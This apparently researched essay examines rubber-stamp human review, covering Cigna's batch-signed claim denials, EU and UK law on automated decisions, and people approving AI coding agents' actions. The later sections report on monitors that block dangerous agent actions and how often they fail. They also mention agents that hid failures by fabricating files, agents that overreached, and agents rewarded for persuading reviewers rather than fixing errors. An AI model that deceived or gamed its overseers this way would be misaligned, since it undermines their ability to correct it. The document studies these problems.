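In 2021 Nick van Terheyden's doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, and a letter with Dopke's signature said the test was not medically necessary. Such a signature certifies that a doctor has applied medical judgement to the claim. If Dopke had only approved a batch without reviewing the claim, the signature lent a doctor's authority to the software's result.

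The signature also has a legal effect. In a state like California, an insurer may not refuse a claim on medical grounds until a qualified person has made that decision. Without a doctor's signature, Cigna would have to pay the claim or fund a proper review. The signature lets the company refuse and shift the cost to the patient or the clinic, even if the doctor has added nothing to the accuracy of the decision. Maryland's insurance regulator, responding to ProPublica's description, said that directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would have trouble meeting the state's requirements.

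Patients can then appeal, but few do. Cigna estimated in an internal document that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. The plaintiffs' figure of about 0.2% comes from 2021 data on insurance sold through public marketplaces, not from data on PxDx. Howrigon said insurers know that many people will grumble and pay a bill of a few hundred dollars.

Suppose that 30,000 of the 300,000 denials were wrong, that 5% of those patients appealed, and that every appeal succeeded. Cigna would correct 1,500 errors and leave 28,500. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but even if 20% of the wrongly denied patients did, 24,000 errors would remain. An insurer that assumed unappealed denials were correct would miss all of these errors.

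Appeals can also fail. A second Cigna doctor upheld van Terheyden's denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although the test was meant to find out whether he was deficient. He won only when an independent doctor reviewed his records, seven months after the test. The second Cigna doctor apparently did look at his records, so giving doctors more time would not prevent every mistake.

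Patients are less likely to challenge a denial if they can't see how the insurer reached it. Cigna says its PxDx letters give the reason for the denial, the coverage policy and instructions for appealing. But patients also need to know whether the doctor who signed had read anything about them, and they can't learn that from the reason or the policy. According to the plaintiffs, Rentsch received a letter in 2016 that mentioned PxDx, but he learned what the system did only from ProPublica's article in 2023. The judge ruled that his claim under California law was too late because of that letter. A patient can therefore miss the deadline for challenging a denial before finding out how it was made.

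The lawsuit may not reveal much more about the system to the public. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) approved the two sides' agreement on protecting confidential material in the case.

### Whether the doctors are a moral crumple zone

The employee in the Uber test car is a good example of what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system they hardly control. Cigna's doctors resemble that employee in some ways. They did not write the list or choose how many claims they were sent, and two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims lacked basic information such as the patient's race and gender. The denial letters carry the doctors' names but not those of the people who designed the list. When van Terheyden received his denial, he knew nothing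 about PxDx and suspected that Dopke had been careless.

But the doctors had more control than the Uber employee. No emergency forced them to sign within seconds, and a licensed physician can refuse to certify a judgement he or she has not made. They might have lost their jobs for refusing, which reduces their blame but doesn't remove it. Treating the doctors purely as victims of the system would also overlook the patients who relied on their signatures.

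The doctors have not taken most of the blame either. ProPublica named three of them, but the lawsuit names only Cigna companies as defendants, and Cigna defends its doctors' work. So far their signatures have done more to protect the denials from challenge than to shield the company from blame. The idea would fit better if a medical board punished individual doctors while Cigna kept the list, the workload and the scorecards.

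### When approving in batches is reasonable

Some denials need no medical judgement. If a clinic bills twice for the same test or uses a code that doesn't exist, a doctor has nothing to add, and the insurer can let software reject the claim and say so openly. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes, use an automatic system to block payment for wrongly coded claims, but not to reject claims on medical grounds. Automatic approvals are also fairly safe for patients, because a mistaken payment costs the insurer or the employer that funds the plan.

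PxDx denials are harder to defend because the rule is medical. Doctors could reasonably exercise their judgement once, when writing the list, and apply it to thousands of cases with the same codes only if nothing in a patient's file could change the answer. Cigna says its medical directors can and would reverse a denial on appeal if they received information showing that the care was necessary. The procedure and diagnosis codes therefore do not always show whether care is necessary, and a doctor who sees only a mismatch between them cannot tell which patients are the exceptions.

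An insurer could measure how common these exceptions are by having independent doctors read a random sample of the files. At five minutes each, 1,000 files would take about 83 hours, less than Cigna's doctors reportedly spent signing the 300,000 denials. If the doctors found almost no errors, that would support using the list as a policy, though in California each patient would still be entitled to a decision by a qualified person.

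## Laws that require a human in the decision

California law specifies who must decide to refuse an insurance claim on medical grounds, which is why Cigna needed doctors to sign off on the claims its PxDx system had selected for refusal. European data protection law instead restricts decisions made without human involvement.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 covers decisions that are "based solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment with no human involvement.

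An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the result. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

Article 22's conditions apply only to decisions that are "solely" automated. A bank whose software refuses loans on its own has to meet them, but if an employee clicks "confirm" on each refusal, the bank can argue that the decision was only partly automated, so Article 22 does not apply. Paying someone to click may be cheaper than complying. Green therefore warns, as other legal scholars had before him, that the rule may encourage rubber-stamping, which it ought to prevent.

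Regulators have tried to close this loophole through how they interpret the law. Guidance from the EU's data protection authorities in 2018 requires human involvement to be more than "a token gesture", and the UK's regulator has said that a decision a human merely rubber-stamps still falls under Article 22. According to Green, some guidance also warns that decisions should count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the system too often.

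That last test could do harm. Suppose a system gets 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no decisions wrong, and a reviewer overrides 50 of them to show that the review is genuine. Even if the reviewer corrects all 10 errors, the other 40 overrides reverse correct decisions, so errors rise from 10 to 40.

### The SCHUFA judgment

Two companies can also split a decision, with one calculating a score and the other's staff acting on it. The leading case on this is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan from the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics.

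A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some that she said was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said its customers made the actual decisions.

In answer to a German court's question, the Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that calculating a score is already an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The effect on applicants was significant because, as the German court had found, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases.

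The judges wanted to close a gap in protection. On SCHUFA's reading of the law, it would not have to explain how it calculated the score, because it had not made a decision. The lender had made a decision but usually could not explain the score, because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced it. An applicant could therefore ask both companies and get no useful explanation.

Since the judgment, having a loan officer who almost always follows the score no longer keeps the scoring outside Article 22. The court also held that the article is a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so such scoring is unlawful unless an exception covers it. The German court seriously doubted that national law provided one.

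The judges did not say how much influence counts as drawing "strongly" on a score, and did not need to, since the German court had put the question in those terms. A lender that refuses 70% of low scorers would be a harder case. The refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of influence. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. The score changed little if the bank's officers would have refused 90 of them without seeing it, but it accounts for more than half of the refusals if they would have refused only 40. To measure the score's influence, the bank would have to let some officers decide without it.

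### The Uber and Ola rulings

Dutch courts have examined what reviewers actually did. On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on claims by drivers who had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud and said that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that a specialist team had examined the cases, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021. The appeal court disagreed, because Uber had not shown that its employees' part in the decisions was much more than symbolic.

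The ruling left Uber to prove that the review was real. This matters because a dismissed driver has no way to know whether anyone opened the file. Uber can produce records of who looked at it and what they considered.

The Ola case concerned smaller, more frequent decisions. The lower court had already held that Article 22 covered Ola's automatic deductions from drivers' pay. The appeal court also applied it to the fraud scores Ola gave drivers and the earnings profiles it used to allocate rides. A driver may never notice losing a single ride to someone else, but many such decisions can significantly reduce their income.

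Drivers built these cases partly on another GDPR right, which lets people request the data an organisation holds about them. A European Commission proposal could weaken this right. Under the proposed wording, set out by the European digital rights network EDRi (2026), an organisation could refuse or charge for a request if the person abuses the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". An employer might accuse a driver of this for gathering evidence for a dismissal claim. A European Trade Union Institute study, reported in Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026), concludes that the proposal would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

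### What the AI Act asks of reviewers

Article 22 of the GDPR specifies almost nothing about what a reviewer should be able to do. The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more specific. Its Article 14 requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to design any system the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must build in oversight measures or identify measures for the organisation using the system to carry out.

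The oversight measures that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems must let reviewers understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. Reviewers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. The Act names automation bias specifically, and the provider must enable reviewers to remain aware of it. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them.

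The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the Act allows exceptions in policing and migration.

Dividing the duties this way reflects the fact that a reviewer cannot make up for a badly designed system or an impossible workload. But Article 14 sets no test of whether oversight is effective. A provider does not have to show what share of errors reviewers correct, or how many correct outputs they make wrong. Being aware of automation bias may also do little to reduce it. Green cites research in which the bias persisted after training and after explicit instructions to verify the system's output. The teachers in Greece were wary of AI grading but still left more of its harsh errors in place.

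### The rules in force in December 2026

Article 14 does not apply yet because in July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to take effect in August. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the uses affected. The delay is longer for AI in products such as medical devices, so a tool that grades students would probably come under Article 14 before one that reads X-rays.

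The same regulation softened a duty that was already in force. Organisations that provide or use AI had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it, but now they must take measures to support that knowledge. A short course can meet this requirement more easily.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Applies in its original wording |
| AI Act duty to support staff's knowledge of AI | Applies in its softer form |
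| AI Act Article 14, stand-alone systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act Article 14, systems built into products | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| Proposed changes to the GDPR | Still under negotiation |
| UK rules on automated decisions | New version applies since February 2026 |

The AI Act dates come from *The EU AI Act* (2026), a guide to the new timetable on the legal blog Data Protection Report.

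The Commission proposed the GDPR changes separately, as part of the same package, in November 2025. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the AI changes became law while the data protection changes fell behind. The Commission wanted to replace the right in Article 22 with a list of cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. That would change less than it seems to, because under the SCHUFA judgment the article is already a ban with exceptions.

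A more important part of the proposal would let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. At present, an applicant can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a loan contract if a bank employee could assess the application. EDRi objects that the rewrite would normalise automated decisions in areas such as jobs and public services.

The Commission's proposed restructuring of Article 22 may not become law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member governments negotiate, appeared to have dropped it. The governments agreed their position in October 2026, and Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expected the European Parliament to settle its own in February. Negotiations between the two can begin only after Parliament has done so.

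The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of the article. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", so adding a nominal reviewer does not exempt it from the rules. The Act also loosened the rules. Organisations can generally make solely automated decisions if they inform people, let them respond and offer human intervention on request. Strict limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. British companies therefore have less to gain from a nominal reviewer, partly because they have fewer restrictions to avoid.

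### Green's survey of 41 policies

Many other countries also require human involvement in automated decisions. To find out what governments were asking for, Green searched for recent laws and bills on AI and privacy and followed references in academic and news articles. He also collected documents about two controversial kinds of American risk score: those used in criminal justice, and the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps a Pennsylvania county decide which reports of child neglect and abuse to investigate. He ended up with 23 laws or bills, 8 pieces of official guidance and 10 documents about the risk scores, and sorted all 41 by the main principle each one set for human oversight.

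| Requirement | Documents | Example | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on "solely" automated decisions | 20 | GDPR Article 22 | A nominal reviewer is enough to avoid the limits |
| Human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a human must make high-impact federal decisions | People often use their discretion to make decisions worse |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines "meaningful" precisely |

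Green's counts do not measure how common each approach is worldwide. Ten of the 14 documents about discretion concern the risk scores he picked because they were controversial. Those documents include court rulings and developers' manuals, which have a different purpose from legislation.

None of the documents defines "meaningful" oversight, but Green finds three recurring ideas in them: reviewers should have the competence and authority to disagree, understand how the system works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of relying on the output. These resemble the abilities listed in Article 14 of the AI Act, so his criticisms of them also apply to the Act.

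### Whether people can do the job

Green first claims that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. In one of his examples, London police officers who had full authority to disagree with matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct at three times the true rate. Understanding the system may not help much either. In several studies, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and in another, people who could see how a model worked were worse at correcting its errors.

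Green also finds it ironic that governments ask staff to check systems that predict better than the staff do. This makes good review difficult, but a reviewer who is less accurate than the system overall can still improve its decisions by intervening only when they have relevant information that the system lacks. The better bail judges did this. Green himself cites an evaluation in which Allegheny's staff overrode many of the screening tool's errors.

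He accepts that better training and design might improve oversight, but says that by how much is an open question. His evidence is therefore stronger against assuming that review works than against review itself. A legislator could respond by requiring an agency to test its reviewers before relying on them.

### Whether a reviewer makes a faulty system acceptable

Green's second claim is that oversight requirements legitimise faulty systems. This is true only if having a reviewer makes people more willing to accept systems they would otherwise have rejected or repaired.

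Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. Because it was worried about errors and bias, the court required a written list of concerns to accompany the score and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that never changes a sentence. If the score does change sentences, the safeguard depends on judges recognising when it is wrong, and the research gives little reason to trust that they can.

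In other cases, officials used the reviewer as a defence. Austria's employment service promoted an algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics pointed to its limits, the service called it only a "second opinion" for staff to review. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

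These examples only partly support the claim, because they do not show that anyone would have given up the system without a reviewer to point to. *Loomis* comes closest, since the court made its approval conditional on the judges' discretion. In the other cases, the same system might have run with no reviewer at all, as happened in Michigan, where unreviewed fraud accusations were wrong about twice as often as reviewed ones.

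### An experiment on the power to adjust

Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested the first part of the claim in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, an online experiment with 292 people. Participants had a prediction task and could take a recommendation from either an algorithm or an equally accurate person. Some had to accept the recommendation unchanged, while others could adjust it.

Participants chose the algorithm about two-thirds of the time. Being able to adjust its recommendations raised that share by 7 percentage points. But the adjustments lowered accuracy, and participants were less likely to intervene when the recommendations were at their worst. If Green is right, we would expect the power to correct an algorithm to make it more attractive without improving the results.

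The result does not show that a reviewer legitimises a faulty public system. The algorithm was as accurate as the human alternative, so participants lost nothing by choosing it. They could also adjust its output themselves. A benefit claimant or voter only hears that an official has that power, and may find this less reassuring.

Greater acceptance can also be good. In earlier experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This improved their predictions, because people who rejected the algorithm relied on their own judgement, which was worse. Whether the power to adjust helps or harms therefore depends on the quality of the system it persuades people to use. A more direct test of Green's claim would be to describe the same error-prone system to two groups of officials,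 mention a human reviewer to only one group, and ask both whether they would adopt the system.

The Dutch rulings suggest that requiring human involvement can help expose empty review, an effect that Green's argument leaves out. Uber's drivers could challenge their dismissals because the law attached consequences to the absence of real human involvement. Although the requirement gave Uber a reason to present its staff as reviewers, a court then had reason to ask what those staff had done. Such a requirement is more likely to expose empty review than to conceal it when the people affected can obtain the records.

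### Dignity, a hearing and an answerable person

Some defences of human review do not depend on accuracy. The computing researcher Reuben Binns, whom Green cites, argues that individual justice requires someone to assess each case on its own merits. A statistical system treats a person as a member of a group with the same recorded features, as SCHUFA openly does. Its predictions may be accurate for the group, but they cannot reflect a circumstance that nobody recorded. Green accepts that decisions involving ethical judgement and context need a human for this reason.

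He also cites Aziz Huq, who doubts that people should have a general right to a human decision. A human may be more biased than a well-designed system, and someone refused a loan may care more about getting the right answer than about who gives it. The case for a human decision is stronger when the question is partly about values, such as whether a parent's conduct justifies taking a child away, because a record of outcomes can't settle that question by itself.

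A hearing can matter even if it doesn't change the result. A driver accused of fraud learns what the accusation is, can explain an odd route, and can expect a reply. The driver gets no such hearing if the reviewer only signs off on the software's decision. Hearings also avoid some of the problems of routine sign-off, because the reviewer sees fewer cases and may learn something in each that the software did not have.

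Requiring an official's involvement in a decision gives courts and superiors someone to question about the reasons for it, but the official can fairly answer only for what they controlled. After the Detroit arrest, the police disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green agrees that the investigation could have been more thorough, but holds the police chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to put an unreliable system into use. Making them answer for that choice would require review of the system before its adoption, which Green proposes as an alternative (discussed later, under changes to review).

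## People who approve the actions of AI agents

Under the EU's AI Act, a reviewer should understand a system's output and be able to stop the system. Someone who uses an AI agent has to understand its output and decide whether to stop it while it is working, sometimes hundreds of times a day.

An AI agent is an AI model with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Most of the evidence about how people supervise agents comes from programmers, who were the first to use them on a large scale.

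### How an agent asks for permission

A programmer who wants a bug fixed describes it to an AI agent, which reads the code, changes it, runs tests and tries again if they fail. Before running a command, the agent may show it to the user and wait for an answer. The user can allow the command, refuse it or, in many products, allow all similar commands from then on. Some agents let the user edit the proposed action, and some ask for approval of a whole plan, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

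Agents differ in how often they ask for approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default before every file change and command, according to *Auto mode for Claude Code*. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and asks for approval when it needs to act outside it, according to *Auto-review*.

An agent's request for approval often shows the command but not what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine, but the script may contain any instructions and the user hasn't seen them. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 problem reports the paper analyses. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information (some reports involved both).

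### A customer who is also the reviewer

A bail judge gets one risk level for one defendant, while a user who approves an agent's actions gets a stream of plans, commands, results and explanations. Whether a step is safe can depend on what came before. Deleting a folder is harmless if the agent created it a minute ago, but not if it holds the only copy of a customer's records. To judge a request to delete the folder, the user has to remember or reconstruct the earlier steps.

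Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current interfaces are not designed to support this work, and point out that the user has to get the task done while also overseeing the agent that does it. In one way this user has more reason to check than Cigna's doctors did, because any lost files may be the user's own. But careful checking slows down every task, and dangerous requests are rare. If reading a request properly takes 20 seconds and one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the user spends more than five hours reading for each dangerous request, and may still fail to recognise it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, quote a programmer who said that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

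### How often people say yes

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many users click without reading, although a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all requests because most are harmless. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the AI reviewer they built for Codex approves about 99% of requests, even though it cannot get tired.

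Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. They probably read plans more closely, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

Researchers need a request that the user ought to refuse in order to measure attention. Anthropic had a research company run coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. For this kind of error, 13.6% is a direct estimate of *c*, the share of errors that a reviewer corrects.

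The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is evidence of approval fatigue, the loss of attention from approving many routine actions. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, since testers missed about 83% of the commands even early in a session. Anthropic also does not report randomizing when the command appeared, so testers who saw it late may have differed in other ways from those who saw it early.

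The testers had nothing of their own to lose, so real users may do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making automated checks the default. Its comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker evidence. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated checks. Users may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

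Programmers describe themselves as more careful than the testers were. Of the 107 who answered Salerno and colleagues' survey questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. About three-quarters said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely. A third said they had become less careful over time.

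An organisation that relies on careless approvals will misjudge how much freedom its agents have. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that when approval is a formality, the agent is more autonomous in practice than the organisation's policy specifies. Such approvals also lend a person's authority to actions that nobody examined, because they are recorded as that person's consent.

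### What changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude Code run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

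That strategy works only if users notice the problem in time. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). So users are paying some attention, but the interruptions don't show that they would catch a dangerous action. Users who approve everything in advance also have more actions left to interrupt.

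Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each reviewer's record to 36.8% in the later half, and comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of reviews and the last. In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

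Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments points to habit, because reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would have inspected the code as closely as before. But the agents may have improved, leaving reviewers less to comment on, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5, perhaps only because reviewers had longer queues.

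### The irony of automation

Mitchell and colleagues argue that using agents erodes skill as well as attention. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation" in 1983. Automation takes over the routine work and leaves the human operator to step in when it fails, but doing that work was how the operator stayed in practice and kept track of what was happening. As the system becomes able to do more, the operator becomes less prepared for the rare case that needs a person.

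Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." For example, a programmer whose agent has written all of her database code for a year no longer practises writing it, but she must still recognise the one command that would destroy data. Approving the agent's requests gives her little practice, because clicking takes much less thought than writing the code.

A reviewer who loses skill must also make fewer mistakes for review to remain useful. Suppose a system has a 1% error rate and its reviewer corrects 40% of the errors. Review then does more harm than good if the reviewer wrongly reverses more than about 0.4% of correct outputs. If the reviewer's skill declines and they correct only 20% of the errors, that limit falls to about 0.2%.

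Only parts of the argument rest on measurement. Anthropic's testers missed more of the dangerous commands later in a session. Mitchell and colleagues also cite studies that link long use of AI to lost skills and weaker analytical thinking. In another study they cite, people who wrote essays with a language model showed less brain connectivity, but this does not show whether someone can supervise an agent. The claim that months of supervising agents make programmers worse at spotting bad actions is an inference. Researchers could test it by giving programmers planted errors before and after months of using agents, and comparing them with programmers who had kept writing their own code.

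One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users evaluate the results a search engine returns, but must authorise an agent's actions as they happen. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. Experienced Claude Code users did change how they supervise, interrupting more often, which gives the objection some support.

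### Careless approvals as training data

Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, which makes the models more likely to produce the kinds of output that people approve of. If developers treat a user's approval of an agent's work as a sign of success, a careless reviewer can affect later versions of the model as well as the current task.

The size of the effect depends on *c* and *w*, the shares of wrong and right outputs that the reviewer rejects. Suppose approval earns the model a reward of 1 and rejection earns it 0. Good work then earns 1 − *w* on average and bad work earns 1 − *c*, so the advantage of doing good work is

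(1 − *w*) − (1 − *c*) = *c* − *w*

A reviewer who rejects 60% of bad work and 2% of good work gives good work a 58-percentage-point advantage in approval rate. If the reviewer approves everything, that advantage disappears, and bad work earns as much as good work.

Appearances can make this worse. Suppose a tired reviewer rejects half of the bad work that looks untidy, but only 5% of the bad work that comes with a confident summary. Adding the summary to untidy bad work raises its chance of approval from 50% to 95%, and correcting the error as well raises it only to 98%. Training would then reward an agent far more for adding the summary than for correcting the error. Lumbroso (2026) writes in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* that an agent that learns what its supervisor accepts "has learned the supervisor, not the task".

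There is some evidence for several links in this loop. Lumbroso cites a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation, whether or not it was correct. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which users preferred models that validated them, and other work in which agents hid failures, for instance by fabricating files. But Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and neither paper documents an agent that got worse because its users approved carelessly. Developers can also train on signals that don't depend on users paying attention, such as whether code passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues note a shift towards feedback from other models, which would weaken the loop but also remove a source of human correction.

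The evidence is clearer that developers use people's approvals to test automated reviewers. Trębacz and colleagues judged how convenient their AI reviewer was by how often it accepted requests that users had approved. If a user had carelessly approved a bad request, the reviewer looked worse for refusing it, much as ICE's detention tool looked worse whenever officers overrode it. The researchers tested safety separately, on artificial dangerous requests. Anthropic tested an early version of its check on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it later, so the test could not include dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

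### A model as the reviewer

Both developers responded to approval fatigue by handing most approvals to a model. In August 2026 Anthropic made automated checks the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. Harmless actions go ahead, while a separate model examines the rest and blocks any that look destructive, irreversible or beyond what the user authorised. After a block, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. If the model keeps blocking actions, the user takes over approvals.

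The AI reviewer for Codex works in a similar way. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate it with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses 7. After 4 of the refusals the agent finds a safer alternative, and after the other 3 it stops to ask the user. Under manual approval, the user would have faced all 720 requests.

Anthropic's check caught the same share of dangerous commands however long the session lasted. Agents work longer without a break when checks are automated, so they take more actions. But the testers let through 86% of the dangerous commands, while the check let through 11%. On those figures, agents would have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous commands for more to get through the check than got past the testers.

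The check did worse on the 52 real actions, missing 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer does not guarantee security.

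Models can also defer to other systems. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether language models that audit code verify an analysis tool's claims. They gave the models functions with a security flaw and the repaired versions, along with notes about each. Some notes were true. Others wrongly described a missing safety check as present or an existing check as missing. The models could have disproved these false claims by reading the function.

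The study covered 11 model configurations and 16,572 audits. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy, because the models tended to look for the supposedly missing check and find it. On the main set of functions, false assurances significantly lowered detection of real flaws in five of the 11 configurations, by 11 to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. One model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao had it verify each claim separately, it refuted more than three-quarters of both kinds, so it could usually detect a false assurance but often didn't check unless told to.

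Telling a model to treat assurances as unverified raised its accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain shrank to about 8 points on new functions and was no longer statistically significant. A separate step that checked each claim before the audit worked better, adding 12 points for one model and 6 for another, though the 6-point gain was not significant.

An AI reviewer might make the same mistake when an agent says that it has tested a change or that the user agreed to it. This is an inference, because Liu and Gao studied notes about code, not requests from agents. Anthropic's check is partly protected because it receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations.

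### The case for asking less often

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. It compares a reviewer who receives five requests a day from an agent with one who receives 500. By the three-hundredth request, the second reviewer is approving requests out of habit and may approve a malicious action that the first would have caught. The paper supports this with modelling, not a study of people.

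If an AI reviewer has to check too many routine actions, OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users to first change the sandbox's boundaries so that those actions fall inside it. OpenAI also set its AI code reviewer to miss slightly more faults in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass tools that raise too many.

But fewer requests do not always lead to better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond the task. One group approved or refused each action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

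The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to 10.9, but the group with rules stopped 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 60% for the group that decided every action. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far when these came up for approval. They may have wanted some of these actions, since almost everyone in both groups let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Yan also recruited some people for the rules group alone, so assignment to the groups was not fully random. Eighteen actions are too few to cause much fatigue, so the result is weak evidence of how someone would handle 500.

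Anthropic's experiment suggests that people would still miss most dangerous commands if the only change were to ask for their approval less often. If that kept them as alert as the testers were early in a session, they would catch about 17% of dangerous commands instead of 5%. The remaining requests also have to concern something the user can judge and has reason to care about. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* decides which actions to review himself by considering who else a mistake would affect. He uses automated checks for all of his own coding, but goes back to approving actions himself when the work affects other teams.

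## Changes to review that have been tested or proposed

Asking for approval less often is one way to make review more useful. Researchers have also tried changing who does the reviewing, what they see and which cases they get, but a change that corrects one failure often makes another worse.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A reviewer who reaches an answer before seeing the system's can compare the two. This should weaken anchoring, whether the other answer comes from a machine or a colleague.

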